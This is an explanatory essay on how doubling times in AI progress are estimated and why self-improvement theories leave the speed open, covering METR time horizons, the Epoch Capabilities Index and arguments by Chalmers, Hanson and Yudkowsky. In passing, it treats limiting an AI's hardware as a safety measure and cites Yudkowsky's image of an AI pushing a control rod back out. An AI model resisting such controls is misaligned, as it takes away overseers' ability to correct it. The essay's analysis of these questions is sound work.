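# Doubling time in AI progress: why theory leaves it open, how it is estimated and what it changes for policy

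## What a doubling time is and how much depends on it

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time the quantity takes to become twice as large. Demographers use the idea for populations, and bankers for savings at compound interest. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has become a common way to express the speed of progress, measured by the computing power behind AI systems or the difficulty of the tasks they can do.

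We learn almost nothing about how much time there is to respond to AI progress from knowing that it is exponential, because that depends on the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every week and one that doubles every ten years both grow exponentially. After one year, the first has multiplied by about five quadrillion, while the second has grown by 7%. In the two years a parliament might need to pass a law, the first would double 104 times and the second would grow by 15%.

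### The equation

Growth is exponential when a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its present size. In symbols, dA/dt = kA, and the solution is

A(t) = A0 · e^(kt)

Here A0 is the amount at the start, t is the time elapsed and k is the growth rate, the proportional change per unit of time. The doubling time T is the time at which A(t) equals 2A0, so e^(kT) = 2 and T = ln 2 / k, or roughly 0.693 / k. For example, a growth rate of 2.08 per year gives a doubling time of a third of a year, or four months. T does not depend on A0, so a large quantity and a small one with the same k double in the same time. The doubling time is constant if and only if the growth is exponential. If k changes over time, a single quoted doubling time is an average over some period.

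People find exponential growth hard to picture. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most people expect change to follow a straight line, whereas each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier growth combined. For example, going from 1 to 8 adds 7, and the next doubling, from 8 to 16, adds 8.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to a thousandfold rise |
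|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 5 × 10^15 times | 10 weeks |
| 89 days | 17 times | 2.4 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 months |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 5.8 years |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 100 years |

The right-hand column is based on the fact that ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The two-year row is roughly the pace of Moore's law, under which chipmakers double the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

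A popular shortcut for finding the doubling time in years is to divide 70 by the yearly percentage growth. This works for slow growth, giving ten years at 7% a year, but fails at the speeds in the middle of the table. A seven-month doubling time means growth of 228% a year, for which the shortcut gives less than four months. The error arises because the shortcut uses the yearly percentage in place of k. The two are nearly equal at 7% but very different once the quantity doubles more than once a year.

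On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to stay flat and then shoot up, but where it seems to bend depends only on how much of the curve the chart shows. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line with slope k, because ln A(t) = ln A0 + kt. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means the doubling time is shrinking.

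### What researchers count as AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a better method gets last year's result with half the operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the number of operations that the older methods would have needed for the same result.

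The other two measures concern what finished models can do. The time horizon comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI is usually several times faster than the human.

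The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single score, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from the model's results on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, as the website Globaia notes. ECI scores therefore have no doubling time of their own, but their rise can be measured in points per year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

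For several of these measures, the doubling time today is a few months. O'Neill and colleagues put it at five to six months for the training compute of leading models between 2010 and 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. METR published newer measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a press account of these measurements that puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The technology writer Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have gone with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that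 rule holds, the ECI's growth of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. None of these measures has a current estimated doubling time of one week or ten years.

A thousandfold rise in time horizon is not a thousandfold rise in ability, though O'Neill and colleagues treat it as one when they infer from the seven-month trend that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

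### Level, rate, shape and date

Disputes about the speed of AI often mix up four things. The level is how much of the quantity there is now. The rate is how fast it grows, expressed as k or as a doubling time. The shape is whether the rate changes. The date is when the quantity crosses some threshold that matters. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

We can know the doubling time well even if we know the time horizons themselves poorly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the attempts at which humans failed would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by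 less than 10% in every variant, because on a logarithmic scale an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with the length of the task can change the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

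Naam notes that on METR's chart for 80% success, the time horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours in early 2026. If "a few" means four, the horizon grew 3,600-fold, which is just under twelve doublings in six years, or about one every six months. Starting from two seconds or eight would change the doubling time only to 5.6 or 6.7 months.

The shape of growth is harder to read from data, because curves that end up far apart start out close together. If a quantity doubles every four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (super-exponential growth), ten doublings take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 64. Yet after two doublings, the faster case is only 12 days ahead of the constant one, and the slower case only 12 days behind. If doubling times kept shrinking by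 10% forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so the quantity would reach infinity at a fixed date. This is called singular growth, and no real quantity can sustain it all the way to that date.

METR compared how well several curves fit the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in a finite time. METR decided against fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because its early part looks just like an exponential and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to fit an S-shaped curve, but it doesn't settle whether a ceiling exists.

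The most recent evidence on the shape of the trend comes from METR's 11 weeks at the AI developer Anthropic, which keeps its own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For any quantity that doubles with a fixed number of index points, this would cut a doubling time of seven months to 3.7 months. Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Even a solid finding would fit either a single step up to a new constant rate or the early part of a rate that keeps rising. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second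 *International AI Safety Report* that, until 2030, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.

The date depends on the level, the rate and the shape together. For constant exponential growth the waiting time is

waiting time = T · log2(threshold / present level)

that is, the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. Suppose that nobody knows the distance to a threshold to better than a factor of 32. Since 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times, the date is uncertain by five doublings. With a doubling time of one week that is five weeks. With four months it is 20 months, and with ten years it is half a century. The same ignorance about the level can be a detail or the whole question, and the rate decides which.

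In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the present point on it, and says it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. He is right at the measured rates, because the difference is 0.4 doublings, or about three months if the doubling time is seven months. If the doubling time were ten years, the difference would be four years. The advice also suits distant thresholds better than near ones. For a threshold ten doublings away, changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven moves the date by almost three years, far more than any plausible error in the level would. For a threshold one doubling away, an error in the level by a factor of 2.3 may mean that a model has already crossed it.

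The threshold can also be vague. Fox started from the 12-hour tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, could manage, and expected that, if the trend continued, AI would manage a week's task in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time and a week of 168 hours, counting nights. A 40-hour working week was only 1.7 doublings away, so AI would reach it in February 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or in August 2026 if each took 3.6 months. According to Faisal, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long by November 2026. Most of the gap between 2028 and 2026 therefore comes from how a week is defined, and the rest from the doubling time.

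An uncertainty of a factor of 32 is realistic. Naam compared the 80% time horizon implied by benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own internal work. He puts the internal horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or ambiguous tasks, and about nine minutes for Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmarks by 20 months or slightly more, and the estimates would differ only in the current level. Naam also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if he is right, the lag lengthens with every further doubling on the benchmarks.

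## Why models of self-improvement do not fix the speed

Measured doubling times are noisy, but the best-known theoretical arguments do not provide a better number on their own. These arguments describe a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and they support conclusions about the shape of growth. Whenever they yield a figure in weeks or decades, that figure comes from a separate assumption about the world.

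### From Good to Chalmers

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and that one a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises:

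1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which Chalmers calls AI+.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which he calls AI++.

Each premise holds only if nothing keeps people or machines from using their abilities. A war, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban could do that.

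Good's loop supports the third premise, and Chalmers states it as a proof by induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by δ. If every machine in the sequence can build a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence can continue without end, and a long enough sequence reaches AI++. The proof depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

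This proof does not include a timescale. Chalmers acknowledges that its conclusion leaves out the words "soon after", and he restores them by adding a premise that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain. He also stipulates the time frames instead of deriving them. He defines "soon after" as within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable and notes that some people would say "within days".

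Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker and AI++ requires a hundredfold gain. Reaching AI++ then takes 49 generations. If the generation time (the time one system needs to produce its successor) is a day, this takes seven weeks, and if it is two years, it takes 98 years. Both cases satisfy every step of the induction. Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the view that artificial agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators, but the induction does not show that this would happen quickly.

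Most of the debate about the proportionality thesis concerns diminishing returns. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never total more than about 21%. He considers this the most serious structural obstacle to the argument but doubts that it is real, because small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Settling this dispute would tell us how much each generation gains, but not how long a generation takes.

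Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", for which he does give a timescale. Ray Solomonoff made the argument in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years while humans design the chips. After machines of human ability take over, the next doubling takes two years, but the faster machines complete the one after that in one year, then the next in six months, then three. These periods add up to four years. That total depends entirely on the initial two-year doubling time, which came from observing the chip industry. If chip speeds had doubled every 20 years, the same reasoning would have given 40 years. Chalmers distrusts hardware trends as a guide because he thinks software is the main bottleneck.

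### The equation and its units

A single equation covers most of these possibilities:

dA/dt = k · A^r

Here A is the level of AI capability as a multiple of its starting level, so A begins at 1. The exponent r, which has no units, expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. The left-hand side is progress per unit of time and A^r has no units, so the constant k must have units of 1/time. When r = 1, k is the growth rate of ordinary exponential growth, and the doubling time is ln 2 / k.

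We can now measure time in multiples of 1/k by writing s = kt. The equation becomes dA/ds = A^r, which no longer contains k. A world where progress takes weeks and a world where it takes centuries follow the same curve if they have the same r, and only the scale of the time axis differs. An argument about returns can therefore establish r, but finding a duration also requires a measured time.

The exponent r does fix the ratio of each doubling time to the one before, which is 2^(1−r). The table gives the doubling times in multiples of 1/k.

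| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | growth slows but never stops |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | exponential |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | infinite at time 1 |

Super-exponential growth can be slower than exponential growth for decades. With r = 2, A reaches infinity in a week if 1/k is one week, and in a century if 1/k is a century. In the second case, the first doubling takes 50 years, during which an ordinary exponential with k = 1 per year would double 72 times.

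The value of r also depends on how we measure capability. Chalmers notes that if his argument succeeds for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, which corresponds to r = 0. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive idea of intelligence, though no choice of measure provides the unit of time that the models lack.

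### Roth's toy model and Christiano's replies

In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Roth used a deliberately simple model of self-improvement to study the effect of diminishing returns. In the model, an AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence I, so the accumulated research R grows at the rate dR/dt = I. The AI's intelligence in turn depends on the accumulated research, I = f(R), so the function f determines how intelligence grows. Twice the research gives twice the intelligence if f is linear, but each further unit of research adds less than the last if f is a root or a logarithm.

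The levels below follow from Roth's equations with a starting value of R = 1, or 2 for the logarithm.

| f(R) | How intelligence grows | Level after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| log R | ever more slowly | about 9 |
| cube root of R | as the square root of time | about 26 |
| square root of R | in a straight line | about 500 |
| R^(2/3) | as the square of time | about 112,000 |
| R | exponentially | about 10^301 |
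| R^1.1 | to infinity in finite time | infinite after about 10 steps |

Roth concluded that an exponential intelligence explosion requires AI design to have no diminishing returns, which he found unlikely. The model supports the claim that this condition is required, but it doesn't specify how long a step takes. A thousand steps take less than three years if each takes a day, and a thousand years if each takes a year. Roth recognized that the rate was a separate question, pointing out that growth of 1% a year is also exponential and that nobody plans for retirement by putting a few dollars into a savings account and waiting for a "wealth explosion".

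Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Roth had picked the wrong baseline because linear returns are not a natural upper limit. He thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for a clever trick to raise efficiency by 10% than by a fixed amount. If each unit of research multiplies efficiency by the same factor, intelligence is an exponential function of research, which gives r = 2 in the earlier equation and infinite growth in finite time. He cited semiconductors, where research spending has grown exponentially but far more slowly than performance. Roth agreed that multiplicative gains made linear feedback more plausible.

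Multiplicative gains alone do not determine the shape of growth, because each successive 10% may take more work to find. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay from about 2012, sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If every tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling time stays constant, because the AI doing the work is also twice as capable. If the work rises less than twofold per tier, growth is super-exponential, and if it rises more, growth is slower than exponential. With a 1.8-fold rise, for example, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Researchers who estimate the "returns to research" from historical data are asking the same question. They often use the letter r for the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In Roth's model that number is the exponent p in I = R^p, and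 the exponent in the growth equation, also written r, is given by r = 2 − 1/p. The two exponents generally differ, but when one equals 1, so does the other.

Christiano's other reply was that exponential growth is a knife-edge case, since any exponent slightly off 1 eventually produces something else. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* applies the same point to economic models and treats the forecasts of explosive growth as a trivial consequence of it. The mathematics is correct, but "eventually" again leaves the timing unspecified. With an exponent of r = 1.05, growth reaches infinity after about 29 times the length of the first doubling. That is nearly ten years if the first doubling takes four months and nearly three centuries if it takes ten years.

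Christiano did address speed when he considered physical capital. He thought that if better AI also requires more machines, and ultimately more raw materials, a singularity might take years rather than weeks to arrive. He could say this because building machines takes a known amount of time, whereas the exponent of f does not specify a length of time.

### An anchor from human research

*Why AI may not foom* models the growth of software quality u as du/dt = s · u, where s corresponds to k. It compares s to the rate of return on a bank account and states that it matters a great deal whether the resulting doubling time is minutes or years. It then tries to find s by comparing the AI with its human makers.

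*Why AI may not foom* considers a case in which AI research begins in 2000 and AI matches the whole community of AI researchers in 2080. The software then embodies 80 research-years of progress. An AI as capable as the whole community should work as fast as the community did, adding one research-year per year. Its growth rate is therefore 1/80, or 1.25% a year, and its doubling time is ln 2 × 80, or 55 years. The essay gives a slightly higher figure, about 58 years, and infers that AI of this kind would not improve rapidly soon after reaching human level.

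The long doubling time comes from the unit of measurement. Counting quality in research-years assumes that human researchers add the same absolute amount of quality every year. The growth rate is then one divided by the age of the field, so an old field must look slow. Starting the count in 1956, usually taken as the birth of AI research, would make the field 124 years old in 2080 and the doubling time 86 years, without any new evidence about AI.

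Suppose instead that when AI reaches parity, human researchers are already doubling the efficiency of their software every six months. An AI that works as fast as they do would then have a doubling time of six months, about 110 times shorter than 55 years. Both estimates assume that an AI as good as its makers works at their pace, and they differ only in how they measure that pace. An AI with fixed resources might not sustain the six-month doubling time, because researchers may owe part of their speed to growing teams and budgets. But if the humans kept working alongside the AI, the total research effort would start at twice the old level.

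The result is just as sensitive to hardware. The essay assumes that doubling the hardware doubles the AI's intelligence and with it the speed of self-improvement. An AI with 100 times the hardware needed for parity would therefore have a doubling time of under seven months, even with the original research-year anchor. For this reason, the essay treats restricting the AI's access to hardware as a safety measure. In a comment under *Why AI may not foom*, one reader rejected the idea that ability scales in proportion to hardware, arguing that on the hardest versions of some planning problems, doubling the hardware lets a program handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000. The reader added that efficiency has a ceiling for any given task and machine, so a program at 25% of the maximum can double its efficiency only twice. This objection limits how many doublings are possible but gives little indication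 of how long each would take.

### An economy with machine labour

The economist Robin Hanson tried to get the missing number from economic data. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, used a standard growth model and let machines do any job that humans can do. The number of human workers grows slowly, but the economy can build as many machine workers as it finds profitable. In his model the economy's growth rate g settles at

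g = (a + α·h + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ express how much output depends on human labour, on ordinary capital and on computers. Hanson set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. He assumed that technology grows by 1% a year and population by 1.5%, and that computer prices halve every two years. This gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. When machines take over human work, α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth then jumps to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

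Hanson's doubling time of months comes almost entirely from the assumed fall in computer prices. If prices halved every four years, the formula would give a doubling time of 2.8 years. If they stopped falling, it would give 16 years, the same as before machine labour. Hanson based the speed of growth on the chip industry's rate of progress, much as in the speed explosion.

The doubling time also depends on the weights. When Hanson raised all of them by 20% and adjusted technology growth to keep the starting point the same, the doubling time fell from 18 months to less than six. This happened because the denominator shrank from 0.23 to about 0.08, and dividing by a number so close to zero gives a much higher growth rate. Keeping a small share of jobs for humans raised the doubling time to 27 months. Economists cannot measure such weights to the third decimal place, yet in a variant in which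 technology improves with production experience, lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating.

Hanson also assumed that the economy can produce new capital instantly and that capital never wears out. Both assumptions make growth too fast. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* notes that a developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, whereas making millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) objects that Hanson's model could instead be too slow, because no worker in it is smarter than existing humans and it therefore leaves out the loop that Good described. The 18-month figure follows from assuming that machines merely replace people, computers keep getting cheaper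 at the old rate and construction takes no time, so actual doubling times could be shorter or longer.

Later work on growth still gives a wide range. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but it warns against high confidence and lists the rate of automation among the open questions. A report on the website of the funder Coefficient Giving gives at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will drive explosive growth this century, with growth reaching 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. It also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so.

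### An extrapolation from past growth modes

Hanson's other attempt, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of exponentials, each faster than the one before. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry, once that mode takes over fully. He added the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. Each change of mode made growth about 150 to 240 times faster. If another change is coming and resembles the earlier ones, dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

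The precision of this estimate, which Hanson called remarkable, comes from his choice of curve. He also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, and its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred version, so the data can barely distinguish the two. In the plain sum, the more recent speed-ups are much smaller, and the next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Across the two fits, the estimates range from nine days to four years, a factor of about 160.

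Hanson's published estimates changed accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of the growth-modes paper, he wrote that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson checked the method by refitting both curves to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. World output rose 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred curve only 22-fold, because it placed the arrival of the industrial mode about 40 years too late. The preferred curve's doubling time for that mode barely changed, from 6.3 years to 6.4, so he judged growth rates more reliable than dates. But the industrial mode was already under way by 1900, so this test can't show that anyone could have predicted it from the farming era. His forecast of a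 doubling time measured in weeks depends on that kind of prediction.

The deeper weakness is that the preferred version rests on only three past speed-ups, one of which starts from animal brains, which Hanson admits are not directly comparable with economic output. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the record could equally reflect one continuous acceleration rather than separate growth modes. The method also doesn't refer to AI or any other mechanism. The size of earlier jumps is a precedent for a doubling time of weeks, so the figure shouldn't be dismissed, but that precedent is a poor basis for planning.

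### Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of historical analogy and asked for the underlying mechanisms. His central question is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains relative to the ability it puts into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky pointed out that the doubling was this slow because a small share of neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If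 the immediate neutrons alone had produced a factor of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

At a factor of 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The two-minute doubling time therefore implies an average generation of a tenth of a second, and the faster one implies less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The return per generation is the same in both cases, but the doubling times differ by a factor of 1,200. Fermi could control the pile because he knew both how many neutrons arrive late and how long they take. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium, and he noted that AI is harder to control in one respect, because uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out.

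He then sketched three scenarios. In the first, each extra unit of performance takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon adds very little. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into itself gains the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain only to 6.915. In the second, returns on reinvestment resemble those of the present world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate, as in Hanson's models. In the third, returns are much higher, and a single system could improve itself rapidly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

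Yudkowsky leaned towards high returns, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He took this as a sign that improvements in brains had not become exponentially harder to find. *Why AI may not foom*, responding to an earlier version of this argument, counters that evolution could improve many things together, including brain size, neuron density and the energy supply from cooked food, whereas an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about software alone, but it is weaker against an AI that can also obtain more chips.

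Even if Yudkowsky is right about the evolutionary record, it constrains only the returns. Each step in that record took more than a million years, and no one expects AI to develop that slowly. His other evidence, such as the progress of chess programs and Moore's law, has the same limitation. These histories can show how much improvement came from a given increase in effort or computing power. They show how long the next improvement will take only if the same things, such as human designers and chip factories, still limit the pace of AI development.

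Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve in a form that historical evidence could disprove. Someone who believes in sharply diminishing returns, for example, should state which past observations would contradict that belief. This would narrow the range for r. He was much less hopeful about timing, and listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

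## What exactly is doubling

Theory does not supply the unit of time, so it has to come from measurement. Researchers can measure the doubling time of a particular quantity, such as the operations used in training or a company's revenue. To measure one for "AI capability", they must first decide how to put numbers on it. Depending on that decision, the same progress can have a doubling time of 17 days, eight months or none at all.

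### What "twice as much" requires

"Twice as much" has a meaning only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero where none of the quantity is left. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the Celsius zero is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and on it, going from 10°C to 20°C is a rise from 283 to 293, or 3.5%.

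A benchmark score measures correct answers on a ratio scale, so 40 is twice as many as 20, but it does not measure skill on such a scale. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. Its mathematical ability may have improved greatly, or it may have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. The post therefore recommends using most benchmark scores only for loose rankings and milestones.

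The ECI is meant to be an interval scale, so its zero and unit are arbitrary. Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* quotes an acknowledgement of this from the paper behind the index: shifting or stretching the whole scale fits the data equally well. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 now. A doubling time for the index is therefore meaningless. At 15 points a year, going from 150 to 300 would take ten years, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would have 50 points and doubling that would take 40 months.

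### Three descriptions of the same chess games

Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that we could equally call this progress exponential, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. In terms of ratings,

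odds of winning = 10^(rating difference / 400)

so every 120 points double the odds. Suppose that a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 120 points a year. Leaving aside draws, which Elo counts as half a win, its results would develop like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 240 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
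| 3 | 360 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 4 | 480 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds double every year and the chance of winning levels off. Someone who saw only one column could correctly report steady progress, exponential progress or a slowdown, depending on which column it was.

The odds do have a true zero, since a player of zero strength always loses. We can therefore say that the odds double every year, but not that the program becomes twice as good at chess. Lewis notes that the best programs would never lose to a human in millions of games, yet we might hesitate to call them millions of times better.

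Odds also depend on how small a difference between contestants the contest can detect. In another of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can detect a 1% difference in productivity will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random.

### One index, several doubling times

The ECI rests on nearly the same mathematics as Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Suppose it rises by a round 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports. This is a straight line, so it has no constant doubling time. To get one, we have to decide how many points count as a doubling:

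doubling time = points per doubling / points gained per year

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define capability as e^ECI because their equations need a quantity that changes by percentages. On this definition, capability doubles each time ECI rises by 0.69 points (the natural logarithm of 2), which takes 17 days. It grows more than three-million-fold a year, though they don't claim that AI becomes three million times as useful.

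| What counts as a doubling | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 points (e^ECI) | 17 days | 3.3 million times |
| 4.5 points (effective compute) | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 5 points (80% time horizon, by Naam's rule of thumb) | 4 months | 8 times |
| 10 points (a round number) | 8 months | 2.8 times |

The compute row comes from another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Across models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. If better algorithms are a perfect substitute for more compute, effective compute also doubles with every 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the substitution may not be perfect, since algorithmic gains seem to be larger for bigger models.

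All four rows fit the same ECI scores equally well, so the index can't be used to determine which doubling time is right. The compute and time-horizon rows are more informative than the other two because they convert ECI points into quantities researchers can measure separately. Anyone who prefers 17 days or eight months has to explain why a gain of 0.69 or ten points, respectively, should count as "twice as capable".

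### What survives a change of scale

Any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order also keeps the dates on which they cross a given threshold. If a model reaches an ECI of 160 in March, it also reaches e^160 on the exponential scale in March. Forecasts stay the same too, if forecasters convert the trend along with the scores. A straight line on the index and an exponential with a 17-day doubling time predict the same date for any given threshold. A policymaker who plans around a specific capability can therefore ignore much of the argument about scales.

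A proportional change in speed stays the same under fewer changes of scale. If Epoch's index rose 1.9 times as fast, the speedup METR found at Anthropic, every doubling time in the table would shrink by that factor, from 17 days to nine or from eight months to just over four. This holds only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the index.

Some conclusions about feedback also stay the same when the capability scale changes. Cunningham and colleagues multiply two elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The first measures how AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and the second measures how research effort responds to AI capability. If returns to research are 1, as they assume, acceleration sustains itself only when the product is above 1. With capability defined as e^ECI, the first elasticity is 6.5,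 so the second must exceed 0.15. If ten ECI points count as a doubling instead, the first is 0.45 and the second must exceed 2.2, but the threshold for the product is still 1. On either scale, one more ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

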